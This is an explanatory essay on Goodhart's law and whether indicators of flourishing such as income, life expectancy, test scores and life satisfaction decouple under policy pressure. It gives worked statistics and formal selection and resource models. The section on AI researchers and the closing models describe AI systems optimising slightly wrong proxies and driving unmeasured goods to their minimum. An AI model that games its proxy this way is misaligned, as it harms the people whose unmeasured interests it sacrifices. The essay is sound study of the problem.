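# Do measures of human flourishing stay correlated when policy pushes hard on one of them?

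## The question and the terms it needs

During the 1990s, several American states began to reward and punish schools based on their pupils' scores on a statewide test. Scores on the Texas test rose very fast, but *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) found that the state's gains on a national test, which carried no rewards, were smaller. The two tests no longer gave similar estimates of how much Texan children had learned.

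Many of the things people want from life usually go together. People in richer countries also tend to live longer, get more schooling and report being more satisfied. The question is whether this pattern holds when a government, school system or health service picks one of these measures and pushes hard on it. It may hold because improving one helps improve the others: a healthy child misses less school, and an educated adult earns more. Or the measures might go together only while nobody is trying to move one in particular, and a determined push would raise that one without raising the others.

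### Indicators, targets and proxies

A person flourishes when the various aspects of their life go well, including health, happiness, meaning, character, relationships and material security. Nobody can measure flourishing directly across a whole population, so governments and researchers rely on indicators, which are numbers that each track one aspect, such as life expectancy or a test score. An indicator becomes a target once somebody attaches rewards, penalties or orders to it. Life expectancy, for example, becomes a target when a government writes it into a health minister's performance contract, which gives some people a personal reason to change it.

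A proxy is an indicator that stands in for something harder to measure. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the examples of test scores for education, step counts for health, and GDP for welfare. A proxy can leave out things that matter, as a step count leaves out most of what makes a person healthy. It can also include everything that matters but weight it wrongly, as a school might if it adds up marks in every subject as if each mattered equally. Other proxies measure something else altogether, and people use them only because it usually accompanies what they care about.

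How much this matters depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard and how widely a person, institution or machine searches for ways to raise the target. A small bonus may lead a teacher to set more homework, while a threat to close the school may lead the head teacher to consider changing the timetable, the choice of which pupils sit the test, or even the marking. The more widely people search, the more likely they are to find a way of raising the score that has nothing to do with learning.

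### How a correlation works

Statisticians describe how closely two indicators go together with a correlation coefficient, usually written *r*. It runs from 1 (a perfect straight-line relation, both rising together) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to −1 (one falls exactly as the other rises). To compute it for two tests across several school districts, take each district's distance above or below the average on each test, multiply the two distances, and add up the products. Then divide by a number that keeps the result between −1 and 1:

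r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x and y are a district's scores on the two tests, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The table below gives invented scores for five districts. The state starts to reward scores on its own test but not on a second test, whose scores never change. The last two columns show two ways the rewarded scores might rise.

| District | Unrewarded test | State test before rewards | State test after, equal gains | State test after, unequal gains |
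|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 50 | 64 | 75 |
| B | 54 | 55 | 69 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 74 | 70 |
| D | 68 | 65 | 79 | 75 |
| E | 66 | 70 | 84 | 80 |
| Average | 60 | 60 | 74 | 74 |
| Correlation with unrewarded test | – | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.51 |

Before the rewards, the sum of products is 210 and the divisor is √(250 × 200), or about 224, which gives a correlation of 0.94. Afterwards, the average on the state test is 14 points higher in both columns, and the average on the other test is unchanged. The correlation falls only in the column where the gains were unequal, with the weakest district drilling hardest. Where every district gained the same 14 points, it stays at 0.94, even though the gains did not carry over to the other test.

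The coefficient can also mislead in the other direction, by dropping even if nobody is worse off. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, imagine a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Differences in those skills were one reason the same pupils did well on two tests, so the correlation between the tests is likely to drop once the training changes those skills.

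Decoupling means that the relation between a target and other indicators weakens, disappears or reverses once someone pushes the target. A correlation across districts or countries at one point in time is only a clue to decoupling. How the other indicators changed while the target was rising is better evidence.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The best-known name for this problem comes from British monetary policy. In the late 1960s the Bank of England set direct limits on bank lending, and many of its officials wanted to stop. The Bank asked Charles Goodhart, one of its economists, to find out whether the amount of money people held moved predictably with their incomes and with interest rates. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that the 1970 estimates looked quite stable, both for narrow money (chiefly cash and current accounts) and for broad money, which also includes deposits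 that earn interest. If the relation was stable, the Bank could steer the money supply through interest rates alone. In May 1971 it published a plan to do so, which Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, calls a decisive break with the old system of controls.

The relation for broad money failed within a couple of years. In 1972 and 1973, lending and broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates implied. Goodhart attributes much of this growth to the new rules, under which banks competed for large deposits by offering much better interest, though critics blamed lax policy. At times, some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing what they borrowed, which increased broad money without anybody buying anything. Narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main measure, kept to its old relation. Goodhart saw something similar in most developed countries,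 where the relation that broke down worst was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred definition of money.

Goodhart stated this observation as a law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, in what he later called a jocular footnote. He originally wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In his 1997 version, he specified that a government was relying on the regularity and dropped the words "tend to".

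Those two words are worth keeping, because the evidence was thin. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account of the phrase's origin reposted on a central-banking blog, describes it as a throwaway line based on limited observation, made after years in which an oil shock and high inflation would have disturbed many such relations anyway. The comparison between preferred and neglected definitions of money is better evidence, since the same shocks hit both. Some of the decline could still be chance, because central banks had picked whichever definition had the best record so far, and a record that good is partly luck. But losing that luck would bring the chosen measure back level with the others, and would not regularly make it the worst. A further complication is that British broad money surged before inflation did, which persuaded most British monetarists that broad money had been the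 right thing to watch all along.

The same account compares Goodhart's law with the Lucas critique, an argument from economic theory that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relations estimated under the old policy may not hold under the new one. Goodhart's law is a little broader because the authorities also have an interest in being seen to hit their targets, so they may change their own conduct or ignore manipulation of the result by those they regulate.

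Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist, had reached a similar conclusion while studying how to tell whether social programmes work. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits him with noticing the problem first and independently. Campbell worried about what would happen as statistics such as the unemployment rate became a regular part of political decisions. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) wrote that the more heavily people rely on a social statistic when they make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". He added that relying on it more also makes it likelier to distort whatever it was supposed to track. He counted these two effects as separate pessimistic laws.

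Campbell admitted that most of the support for them was anecdotal. In Chicago, people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate precautions and the census had hardly any. Campbell attributed this to the fact that jobs, money and power had long depended on the votes, while politicians had made little use of the census until recently. In Texarkana, a school programme paid private contractors according to each pupil's gain on an achievement test, and the contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought that achievement tests may well be valuable while teachers are aiming at general competence, but that they lose that value once the score becomes the goal.

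Campbell described a matter of degree, and he thought some indicators were less vulnerable than others. He wanted researchers to study those that seemed relatively immune, such as the census and the cost-of-living index, and to copy whatever protected them. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator found the cheating. Campbell also expected that using several imperfect indicators together would help, though he noted that an earlier writer on performance measures had doubted it.

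The version most people quote today comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not from Goodhart or Campbell. Her *'Improving ratings'* (1997) is about the spread of audit in British universities, which by then faced national scrutiny of their teaching, research and administration. She wrote that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre (2000) notes that Strathern was following an essay on accountability by Keith Hoskin. As FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* records, the remark concerned examination performance. Strathern's example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes students less as everybody comes to expect it. Even if nobody cheats, the grades bunch together, leaving little variation to correlate with other measures. Quoted without the example, the sentence has become a rule with no "tend to" or "the more", which is a stronger claim than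 Goodhart or Campbell had evidence for.

### What people mean when they say the correlation broke

Part of the confusion around these laws is that "the correlation broke" can describe three quite different events.

The figure may have become false. Campbell cites research on American police departments whose superiors judged them by their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Some officers did not record complaints, or recorded them only after solving the case. Burglars caught in the act could get lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which they had probably not committed. The clearance rate rose although the police had not solved more crimes. The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) explained Goodhart's law in this sense, as the claim that a statistic is accurate until someone uses it for control.

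The figure may also be accurate while other goods no longer rise with it. An employment office rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, and they conducted quick interviews that did little to place people in suitable work. The count of cases was accurate, but handling more cases no longer meant helping more people.

Another possibility is that other goods fell. Soviet factories made the heaviest nails they could when planners judged them by the weight of their output, and the smallest when planners counted items. The tonnage was real, but the nails people needed were in short supply. Campbell's gravest example is the body count in Vietnam, where the American army judged units by the number of enemy dead they could show. He blames that pressure for the massacre of civilians at My Lai, though he cites no source for this account of the soldiers' motives.

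Only some of these events help show whether human goods rise and fall together. If the police falsely record burglaries as solved, the town has not become safer, so the case can't show whether a safer town is also a happier one. It does show how easily people can fake a number. Testing whether goods move together requires cases where the targeted good actually improved, so that one can check what happened to the others. Real and faked gains are not always easy to separate. The Texarkana pupils did answer the questions correctly, so their scores were an accurate count of right answers but not an accurate measure of what they had learned.

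### Why AI researchers ask the question

Nobody knows how to specify everything that makes a life go well, so anyone who sets an AI system a goal has to give it a proxy, a problem Neth studies using a formal model. A system that pursues one human good very skilfully may deliver most of the others if they are closely linked, but little else if they separate easily. This is part of the debate over value fragility, the claim that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values leads to outcomes that are worth little by the right ones. Manheim and Garrabrant sort the ways a proxy can fail into four kinds and argue that the danger grows with the power directed at the proxy, which makes it especially serious for AI. Ministries and school boards have pursued proxies for decades, and the effects on real people are on record. But they push far less hard than a capable machine might, so a link between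 goods that survived a government campaign could still break under an AI system.

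## How closely measures of flourishing move together when none is the target

Judging whether a campaign broke the correlation between two measures requires knowing how strong the correlation was before. Researchers have mostly measured such correlations across countries, with income as one of the two measures because nearly every government publishes it. They usually use GDP per capita, the value of what a country produces in a year divided by its population. Most governments want it to grow, so it is under some pressure, but few tie rewards or penalties to it.

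### Income and length of life

The demographer Samuel Preston (1975), in *The Changing Relation between Mortality and Level of Economic Development*, plotted life expectancy against national income per head for the 1900s, the 1930s and the 1960s. In each period, the data followed a curve that rose steeply among poor countries and flattened among rich ones. Economists now call it the Preston curve.

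Recent figures follow the same shape. *Beyond a single story* (Case, Counted and colleagues, 2023) lists GDP per capita (at market exchange rates) and life expectancy for 22 countries. In its tables, the correlation between life expectancy and the logarithm of income is about 0.85. The logarithm treats every doubling of income as equal, and in these countries a doubling goes with about three and a half more years of life. An extra $1,000 a head therefore goes with about two more years of life in a country at $2,000 a head, but only about five more weeks in one at $50,000.

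Even a correlation this high allows plenty of exceptions. India and Nigeria had almost the same income per head in these figures, at a little over $2,000, yet Indians could expect to live 70 years and Nigerians 53. Americans had more than twice the income of Spaniards but lived five years less.

Preston also noticed that the whole curve had moved upwards between the 1930s and the 1960s, so people in a country with the same income lived longer than before. He estimated that income growth explained only 10 to 25 per cent of the world's gain in life expectancy over those decades, and attributed the rest to factors that did not depend on a country's own income, such as new medicines and public health methods. This makes it hard to tell how much growth contributed when a country grew richer and healthier at once. *The role of alcohol control policy on the level of alcohol consumption* includes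 figures for ten South-East Asian countries from 2000 to 2022. An extra $1,000 of income per head went with 2.8 more years of life while a country was in the low-income group, and with about half a year once it reached the lower-middle group. Some of those years would probably have come without growth, because medicine was improving over the same period.

In Kerala, a state in southern India, health and schooling rose together while income lagged behind. In the early 1970s life expectancy there was about 62 years, compared with about 50 in India as a whole, although income per head was below the Indian average. Kerala's governments had spent heavily on schools, including schools for girls, and on local clinics. Jobs did not keep pace, and many workers left for the Gulf states.

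### Income and basic needs

The economist Lant Pritchett makes the strongest case that measures of flourishing move together. In *National Development Delivers* (2022), he compares countries on the Social Progress Index, which combines more than fifty indicators of well-being and leaves out income. A productive economy, a capable administration and a government that responds to its citizens together account for nearly all the differences between countries on the index. Pritchett finds no country that scores high on these three features and low on well-being, or the reverse. He also finds that income matters most for basic needs and in poor countries, and less for outcomes such as social inclusion or the environment.

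The tables in Case and colleagues fit the part about basic needs. The share of people who told Gallup pollsters that they had lacked money for food ranges from 3.6 per cent in Sweden to 72.2 per cent in Nigeria, and its correlation with the logarithm of income is about −0.88. A correlation this strong is unsurprising, since food is one of the first things poor people buy with extra money.

But the countries that do well in Pritchett's comparison have both rich economies and competent states, so the comparison can't show what would happen to a country that pursued growth and let its administration decay.

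### Income and satisfaction with life

Researchers disagree much more about whether money also makes people more satisfied. In *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974), Richard Easterlin found that richer people in a country were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans had not clearly become happier between 1946 and 1970, though their incomes had grown a great deal. This became known as the Easterlin paradox.

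Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, argued that there was no paradox. Using Gallup's 2006 poll of about 130 countries, they found a correlation of about 0.8 between the logarithm of income and people's average rating of their lives. A given proportional difference in income went with about the same difference in ratings between countries as between people within a country. They also showed that in Japan, the usual example of growth without happiness, the main survey had changed its questions several times, and that satisfaction had risen during the periods when the question stayed the same. They acknowledged that the United States remained an exception.

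Easterlin replies that growth and satisfaction should be compared over long periods. In *The Happiness–Income Paradox Revisited* (2010), he and several colleagues compared them in 37 countries and found no significant relation over periods of ten years or more. Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor extended the argument with newer data in *The Easterlin Paradox* (2020). They accept that satisfaction falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, but say their critics mistake this for a long-term trend. They explain the paradox by saying that people judge their income against other people's, so nobody feels much better off when everyone gets richer.

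The wording of the question also matters. Gallup measures life evaluation by asking people where they stand on an imaginary ladder from the worst possible life (0) to the best possible life (10). Lomas, Koga and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures*, compared this with two simpler questions across 22 countries. GDP per capita had a correlation of 0.58 with the ladder, 0.05 with life satisfaction and −0.08 with how happy people usually feel. They suspect that the image of a ladder makes people think about status and money. That may be part of the explanation, but Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026), in *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril’s Ladder*, point out that interviewers in this survey had also reminded people of the ladder before asking about life satisfaction.

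With so few countries, the estimates are rough. The 95 per cent interval for the ladder runs from 0.21 to 0.80, and the one for life satisfaction from −0.38 to 0.46. Stevenson and Wolfers also found a positive relation in larger surveys that asked about satisfaction directly, so 22 countries are not enough to overturn their result. But the results from these countries do make it risky to treat the ladder as a summary of everything people care about.

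### The Global Flourishing Study

*The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first wave of a survey in those 22 countries. Gallup interviewed 202,898 people, mostly in 2023, using samples meant to represent each country's adult population. The researchers divide flourishing into six domains and ask two questions about each, which people answer on a scale from 0 to 10.

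| Domain | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Satisfaction with life as a whole | How happy one usually feels |
| Health | Physical health | Mental health |
| Meaning | Whether what one does is worthwhile | Whether one understands one's purpose in life |
| Character | Acting to promote good even when it is difficult | Giving up some happiness now for more later |
| Relationships | Contentment with friendships and relationships | Whether relationships are as satisfying as one would want |
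| Financial security | Worry about monthly expenses | Worry about safety, food or housing |

A country's flourishing score is the average of all twelve answers. The next table lists these scores alongside the average answer to the purpose question, from *Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses for wave 1*, and the World Bank income figures in Lomas and colleagues. The incomes are adjusted for price differences, so the poorer countries appear richer than they would at market exchange rates.

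| Country | Income per head ($ thousand) | Flourishing | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 81.7 | 7.11 | 6.99 |
| Hong Kong | 71.5 | 7.12 | 7.24 |
| Sweden | 70.2 | 7.10 | 6.65 |
| Germany | 69.3 | 7.01 | 7.08 |
| Australia | 69.1 | 7.01 | 6.85 |
| United Kingdom | 58.9 | 6.79 | 6.64 |
| Israel | 53.4 | 7.87 | 8.44 |
| Spain | 52.8 | 6.90 | 7.34 |
| Japan | 50.2 | 5.89 | 5.67 |
| Poland | 49.5 | 7.55 | 7.77 |
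| Turkey | 44.2 | 6.32 | 7.20 |
| Argentina | 29.4 | 7.14 | 7.92 |
| Mexico | 25.6 | 7.64 | 8.44 |
| Brazil | 20.6 | 7.02 | 7.80 |
| Egypt | 18.8 | 7.32 | 7.96 |
| South Africa | 15.8 | 7.07 | 8.07 |
| Indonesia | 15.6 | 8.10 | 8.87 |
| Philippines | 10.8 | 7.71 | 8.45 |
| India | 10.2 | 6.87 | 8.04 |
| Kenya | 6.3 | 7.28 | 8.51 |
| Nigeria | 6.3 | 7.37 | 8.36 |
| Tanzania | 4.0 | 7.19 | 8.02 |

VanderWeele and colleagues report that people in richer countries tend to rate their lives higher on the ladder and feel more secure about money, but often report less meaning, weaker relationships and less concern for doing good. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Measuring a life well lived* describes a slight fall in the overall flourishing score as GDP rises, but the correlation in the table is about −0.29, too weak to distinguish from zero with 22 countries. The correlation between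 GDP and purpose is about −0.73.

### Testing the link between income and purpose

A correlation of −0.73 from 22 points has a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.44 to −0.88, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the interval assumes a random sample of countries, and the researchers chose these partly for size, diversity and ease of surveying, and included no low-income countries. Japan is an outlier, but leaving it out strengthens the correlation to about −0.81.

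Most of the −0.73 correlation between income and purpose comes from the gap between richer and poorer countries, which also differ in religion, family life and history. The ten richest places average 7.07 on purpose and the other twelve 8.14. Among the ten richest, the correlation is only about −0.14. There is little sign that each extra step of growth goes with a bit less purpose.

People in different countries may also use the scale differently. Some cultures discourage extreme answers, and translators may not find an exact match for "purpose". But Sweden comes second on the ladder and 19th on meaning, as VanderWeele (2025) notes in *Insights From the Global Flourishing Study*. If Swedes simply avoided high numbers, they would do so on both questions. Japan's low scores also persist on yes-or-no questions. Japanese respondents were the least likely to say they had an intimate friend, according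 to the Harvard Gazette's *More proof that money isn’t everything*. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that people in some countries more readily agree with whatever an interviewer reads out. That would inflate their scores on the purpose question, which asks people to agree or disagree with a statement, but not on the ladder.

Age doesn't explain the gap. Rich countries have older populations, and the average purpose score rises with age, from 7.33 among people aged 18 to 24 to 7.88 among those over 80. That should raise rich countries' scores.

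Religion is a much more plausible explanation. People who never attend services average 7.19 for purpose, and those who attend more than once a week average 8.49, a difference slightly larger than the gap between the two groups of countries. An earlier study by Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener also found less meaning in richer nations, and *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life* reports that average religiousness accounted for the relation in that study. VanderWeele and colleagues think declining religion may explain much of the pattern in their own data. Israel, which is rich, fairly observant and scores high for purpose, fits that account. The implications for policy depend on why rich countries are less religious. If growth itself makes countries less religious, pursuing it may indirectly reduce people's sense of meaning, but if the countries differed in religiousness for older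 reasons, growth may have played no part.

Interviewing the same people again should eventually help. Baylor University's *World's Largest Study of Human Flourishing Opens Its Data to the Public* (2026) announced that anyone could use data from the first two waves starting in April 2026, and that researchers who register their plans could also use the third. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) reports that 62 per cent of the original participants took part in the second wave, with rates ranging from 90.5 per cent in mainland China, which joined late, to 23.5 per cent in Hong Kong. The two interviews were about fourteen months apart on average. National income barely changes in that time, and a person's sense of meaning usually doesn't change much either, so researchers can't yet learn much from these waves about the effects of decades of growth.

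### People, countries and time

Within countries, the measures move together far more consistently. Lomas and colleagues calculated the correlations among the ladder and the twelve flourishing questions across individuals in each country, then averaged them over the 22 countries. All 78 pairs were positively correlated. The weakest correlation, 0.13, was between financial security and the ability to put off pleasure. Life satisfaction correlated at 0.61 with finding one's activities worthwhile and at 0.35 with freedom from money worries.

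These links vary a lot from place to place. Padgett, Felton and colleagues found that the average correlation between life satisfaction and the other questions was 0.24 in Kenya and 0.72 in Hong Kong. Some of the correlation may be an artefact, because the measures look related when a good mood lifts all of a person's answers, or when someone answers 7 to everything to finish sooner. Case and colleagues cite a separate study of ten countries, which found that financial stability was almost unrelated to the other domains in most places and weakly negatively correlated with several of them in countries such as Cambodia and Colombia.

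Two measures can be positively correlated among people within each country but negatively correlated among countries. Suppose three people in a poor, religious country score 7, 8 and 9 for meaning and 4, 5 and 6 for satisfaction, while three people in a rich, secular country score 5, 6 and 7 for meaning and 6, 7 and 8 for satisfaction. Within each country, people with more meaning are more satisfied, and the correlation is 1. But the poor country averages 8 for meaning and 5 for satisfaction, while the rich one averages 6 and 7, so the relation between countries is negative. *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life* reports a similar pattern in real surveys, with a positive relation between the two among individuals and a correlation of −0.33 among nations. One explanation is that people turn to religion to cope with hardship, which gives them meaning but does not remove the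 hardship.

Measures of flourishing can move together differently over time than they do across people or countries at a single moment. If Easterlin is right that people judge their income against other people's, a raise makes one person more satisfied, but doubling everyone's income does little for anyone's satisfaction. A government that plans to raise incomes would learn most from a trial that raises some people's incomes and tracks how other parts of their lives change, but most of the correlations in this field come from comparing people or countries at a single moment.

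### Putting several indicators into one number

Judging a government on all goods together is one way to keep it from neglecting some of them. The flourishing score combines them in a plain average, so an extra point of financial security can make up for a missing point of meaning. Countries' ranks depend on which questions are included. Without the two financial questions, Sweden drops from 13th to 18th and Brazil climbs from 15th to 9th.

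Governments pay more attention to the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990. It combines health, education and income. Each gets a score between 0 and 1 that shows how far a country has come between a fixed minimum and maximum:

score = (actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

For life expectancy the limits are now 20 and 85 years, so a country at 72 years scores (72 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 0.8. Income runs from $100 to $75,000 a head and enters as a logarithm, because an extra dollar does less for the rich. Until 2010 the index was the arithmetic mean of the three scores, and since then it has been their geometric mean:

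before 2010: HDI = (health + education + income) / 3

since 2010: HDI = ∛(health × education × income)

The 2010 revision also changed some indicators, including those for education. The invented scores below show only the effect of the new average.

| Country | Health | Education | Income | Old average | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Lopsided | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.600 | 0.545 |
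| Lopsided, after a push on health | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.633 | 0.565 |
| Lopsided, after a push on income | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.633 | 0.600 |

Under the old formula, the balanced and lopsided countries have the same index, and raising any of the lopsided country's scores by a given amount has the same effect on its index. The lopsided country has a lower index under the new formula because its scores are uneven, and raising its weakest score adds nearly three times as much as raising its strongest. A government that wants a higher index now has a reason to improve whatever it has neglected.

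The lopsided country has no reason to protect what it already does well. If its health score falls from 0.9 to 0.8 while its income score rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the old average stays at 0.600, but the new one rises from 0.545 to 0.577. The index therefore improves even though life expectancy has fallen from 78.5 years to 72, because income has risen from about $730 a head to about $1,410. Martin Ravallion (2012) made a similar objection in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, arguing that the new formula puts far too low a value on extra years of life in poor countries.

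## Formal models of when a correlation survives pressure

A government cannot tell from a correlation of 0.85 between income and length of life what will happen to one if it pushes hard on the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the best policy for a proxy may not be the best for the goal, even if the two are positively correlated in some reference population. But this does not mean that every proxy becomes harmful under pressure. Researchers in statistics, computer science and economics have modeled the cases between these extremes. Their models differ mainly in whether policy raises the proxy by selecting the highest scorers, moving resources, paying people or intervening in a causal chain.

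### Picking the highest scorers

Suppose a ministry ranks its schools by a state test and picks the top 5 per cent as models for the rest. No school has changed how it teaches. How will the chosen schools do on a second test that the ministry did not use in the ranking?

Assume that scores on both tests follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) and that their correlation across all schools is *r* = 0.8. Scores are in standard deviations above or below the average. The correlation among the chosen schools is then:

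h = φ(c) / p

v = 1 + ch − h²

r among the chosen = r√v / √(1 − r² + r²v)

Here p is the share of schools chosen, c is the cut-off score, φ(c) is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off, h is the average state-test score of the chosen schools, and v is the variance of their scores (the average squared distance from their mean). For the top 5 per cent, c is 1.645, h is 2.06 and v is 0.138. The correlation among these schools is therefore 0.8 × 0.372 / 0.670, or about 0.44. Their average on the second test is r × h, or 1.65.

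| Schools chosen | Correlation between the tests | Average on the state test | Average on the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Top half | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Top 5 per cent | 0.44 | 2.06 | 1.65 |
| Top 1 per cent | 0.38 | 2.67 | 2.13 |
| Top 0.1 per cent | 0.33 | 3.37 | 2.69 |

The correlation falls because the chosen schools all have similar scores on the state test, while everything else that affects the second test varies as much as before. Yet the more strictly the ministry selects schools, the better the chosen schools do on the second test. A low correlation among top performers is therefore poor evidence that a target has stopped working.

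The ministry's schools are 2.06 standard deviations above average on the state test but only 1.65 on the other test, because some of them were lucky on the day of the state test. Manheim and Garrabrant call this loss the regressional form of Goodhart's law and regard it as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out how far the gains continue. They treat the target as the goal plus an error, both normally distributed. If a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and k the covariance between them (how far they move together), then for a high cut-off m:

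average goal above the cut-off ≈ m × (a + k) / (a + b + 2k)

A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to a = 1, b = 0.5625 and k = 0, which makes the fraction 0.64. Raising the cut-off by one point then raises the goal by about 0.64 points on average, without limit, even as the correlation among those above the cut-off falls towards zero. This case is called benign. As long as all the variables are normally distributed, a positive correlation is a safe guide for choosing, because a stricter cut-off always raises the average value of the goal.

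### When large errors are not rare enough

That reassuring result depends on the bell curve, under which very large errors are very rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, examined other distributions. They write the target as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is an error unrelated to it. The correlation between target and goal is then 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the goal. But two errors with the same variance can have very different tails, meaning that the probability of very large values falls quickly for one and slowly for the other.

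An invented example shows the difference. Imagine a large stock of school programmes whose true benefit lies anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A programme's score is its benefit plus an error of at least 0.1, and the chance that the error exceeds some larger number x is (0.1/x)³. An error twice as large is always eight times rarer, which is what statisticians call a power law. Here ε² is 0.09, so the correlation between score and benefit is 0.96. For any pass mark m of 1.1 or more:

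average benefit of the programmes that pass = m / (2m − 1)

The last column of the table replaces the power-law error with an exponential error of the same variance. In an exponential distribution, errors become rarer by the same proportion with each equal increase in size.

| Pass mark | Programmes that pass (power-law error) | Average benefit, power-law error | Average benefit, exponential error |
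|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 20 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1 in 2,700 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 1 in 89,000 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 1 in 850,000 | 0.53 | 0.91 |

With a power-law error, a moderate pass mark nearly doubles the average benefit of the programmes that pass, but a very high one loses almost all of that gain. To pass at 1.1, a programme with a benefit of 0.9 needs an error of 0.2, while one with a benefit of 0.1 needs an error of 1.0, which is 125 times rarer. To pass at 10, they need errors of 9.1 and 9.9, and the larger is only about 1.3 times rarer, so passing is very weak evidence of a high benefit. With an exponential error, raising the pass mark eventually stops increasing the average benefit but doesn't reduce it. With a normal error, the average benefit would keep rising towards 1.

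The outcome also depends on how hard the ministry optimises. A ministry that picks the highest-scoring of 20 programmes stops near the peak, but one that searches a million programmes, using the same score with the same correlation of 0.96, ends up with a programme little better than a random pick.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a more general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average goal among cases above the cut-off returns to its level without selection as the cut-off rises. If the error has a light enough tail and the goal has no upper limit, that average rises without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that when the goal and the error both follow power laws and the goal has the thicker tail, the correlation at the very top approaches 1, because an extreme score then usually comes from an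 extreme goal.

Assuming that goal and error are independent is a strong assumption for policy, since a school that teaches badly has more reason to cheat. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which errors have the thickest tails where the goal is lowest, and the average goal falls without limit as selection tightens. Majka and El-Mhamdi studied a milder case in which large errors occur mainly where the goal is low. The average goal above a high cut-off m is about (η/m)^(b − 1), where η is the smallest possible error and b is larger for thinner tails. Doubling the cut-off divides the average goal by four if b is 3, and by eight if b is 4. Thinner tails make the average goal fall faster because a large error is then a surer sign of a low goal. When goal and error are independent, thinner tails have the opposite effect.

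These papers define "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further pushing is useless and strong when it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi call it strong only when the goal falls to its minimum. The power-law programmes above are strong under the earlier definition but weak under the later one, because their average benefit falls back to 0.5, not to 0.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know in advance which case applies, because measuring the error requires knowing the goal. They think the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, whose errors can grow in many directions that the target does not constrain. Policy makers also have difficulty knowing which case applies, because an audit measure reveals the ordinary errors but few observations come from the tail. The harmful case is a less convincing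 default for policy, however, because many official targets have a ceiling. A pass rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, which limits the size of its error, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents the collapse they describe. A ceiling does not prevent a school from reaching 100 per cent by fraud.

### When goods compete for the same resources

In these models, picking a high scorer doesn't reduce anything else, but governments have to pay for what they push. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of goods, each with a lower bound. Increasing any good raises total value but uses limited resources. An optimiser then raises a proxy that includes only some of the goods.

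They prove that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every good missing from the proxy is at its lower bound there. If a missing good were still above its lower bound, the optimiser could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a good in the proxy, and score higher, so that state would not be final.

The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its total value is the sum of four measures: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose each measure starts at 5, for a total of 20, and cannot go below 0. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement raises each to about 7.1 and cuts the other two to 0, so the total falls to about 14.1.

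Neth uses a smaller example that makes the path easier to follow. There are two goods, x and y (say happiness and beauty), neither of which can fall below 0. Total value is x + y, and the limit on resources is:

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each extra unit of either good takes twice as many resources as the one before. The best possible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Suppose someone starts at (3, 3), maximises x alone, and gives up y only when resources run out.

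| Stage | x | y | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| y cut to 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| y cut to 1 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| y cut to 0 | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

Pushing on x helps at first because there are spare resources. After that, raising x further means giving up more and more y for each unit gained. The final cut lowers y by one unit and raises x by only 0.08. Total value ends at about 4.25, down from 6.

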